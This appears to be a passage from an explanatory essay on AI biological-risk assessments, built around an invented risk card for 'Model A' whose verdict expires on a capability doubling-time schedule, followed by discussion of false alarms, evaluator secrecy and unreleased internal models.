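This invented page shows how a developer could combine the methods for experimental planning. Model A is weaker than the leading models, and its developer has not added special safeguards for biology.

| Entry | Model A: experimental planning |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Low risk: the model would not meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm |
| Scope | Model A and its updates in the company's own products; no fine-tuning by customers and no release of weights |
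| Measured ability | Experts approve 80% of its plans for harmless projects that take a specialist five hours to plan |
| Dangerous level | The same approval rate for 40-hour projects |
| Margin | 8, reduced to 4 in case testers found only half of the model's ability |
| Doubling time | Four months expected; two months in the fast case |
| Tests finished | 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry date | 1 April 2027, using the fast case |
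| Owner | Head of biological risk, who must renew the verdict or withdraw it |

The second half of the page lists the conditions.

| Condition | Indicator | Reassess if | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices cannot easily buy laboratory work | Monthly quotes for a harmless experiment | A provider stops reviewing orders or opens to AI agents | Biosecurity analyst |
| The product cannot control laboratory equipment | List of new connections, before each launch | Anyone proposes such a connection | Product manager |
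| Novices with a model still fail at most laboratory work | Monthly search for new trials | A trial finds a clear benefit across a whole sequence of tasks | Research scientist |
| Suppliers screen most DNA orders | Quarterly review of rules and market share | A large supplier stops screening | Policy adviser |
| Few users without training ask for long experimental plans | Weekly sample of conversations | Their share doubles within a month | Head of monitoring |

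The third condition needs particular care, because wet-laboratory trials usually test models that are already about a year old when the results appear.

Suppose a cloud laboratory opens to AI agents in January. The biosecurity analyst reports it, and outside experts conclude that ten-hour plans are now dangerous. The measured ability is still five hours, or ten after the allowance for weak testing. The margin has therefore fallen from 4 to 1, and since log₂(1) is zero, no doublings remain. The verdict expires immediately, more than two months before its expiry date, although no test score has changed.

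The numbers on such a page look more exact than they are. Experts could reasonably put the dangerous level at 20 hours or at 80, which in the fast case would move the expiry date two months earlier or later. The page at least makes this disagreement visible and shows who has to settle it.

### False alarms, secrecy and surprises

The more indicators a developer watches, the more false alarms it will get. If each of the five indicators on Model A's page had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given month, there would be at least one false alarm in about 23 percent of months. With 20 indicators, there would be at least one in 64 percent of months. Staff who repeatedly carry out full assessments because of false alarms may start to ignore the warnings or raise the limits. Having one analyst quickly check each warning, and doing a full assessment only if the concern remains, would reduce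 the unnecessary work.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know how long an assessment will stay accurate. Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access to internal data, then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from the public version of their assessment. The company said it didn't want to help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern. But METR also found that Anthropic's public report from August understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An expiry date based on that report would have been too late.

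Unreleased models add to the problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased internal models were behind the acceleration in Anthropic's development. An evaluator with access to such models could publish an expiry date for its assessment without publishing the supporting evidence. Companies would probably accept this, since METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator, whose access depends on the company's goodwill.

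Any list of changes to monitor will miss some. The developer of Model A might watch every cloud laboratory but miss a cheap new kit that does the same work at home. Asking outside specialists to look for gaps and studying incidents at other companies would help, but neither can make the list complete. The expiry date should therefore apply even when no indicator shows a change. If nobody has renewed the verdict by 1 April, the developer should stop relying on it and treat Model A as untested.
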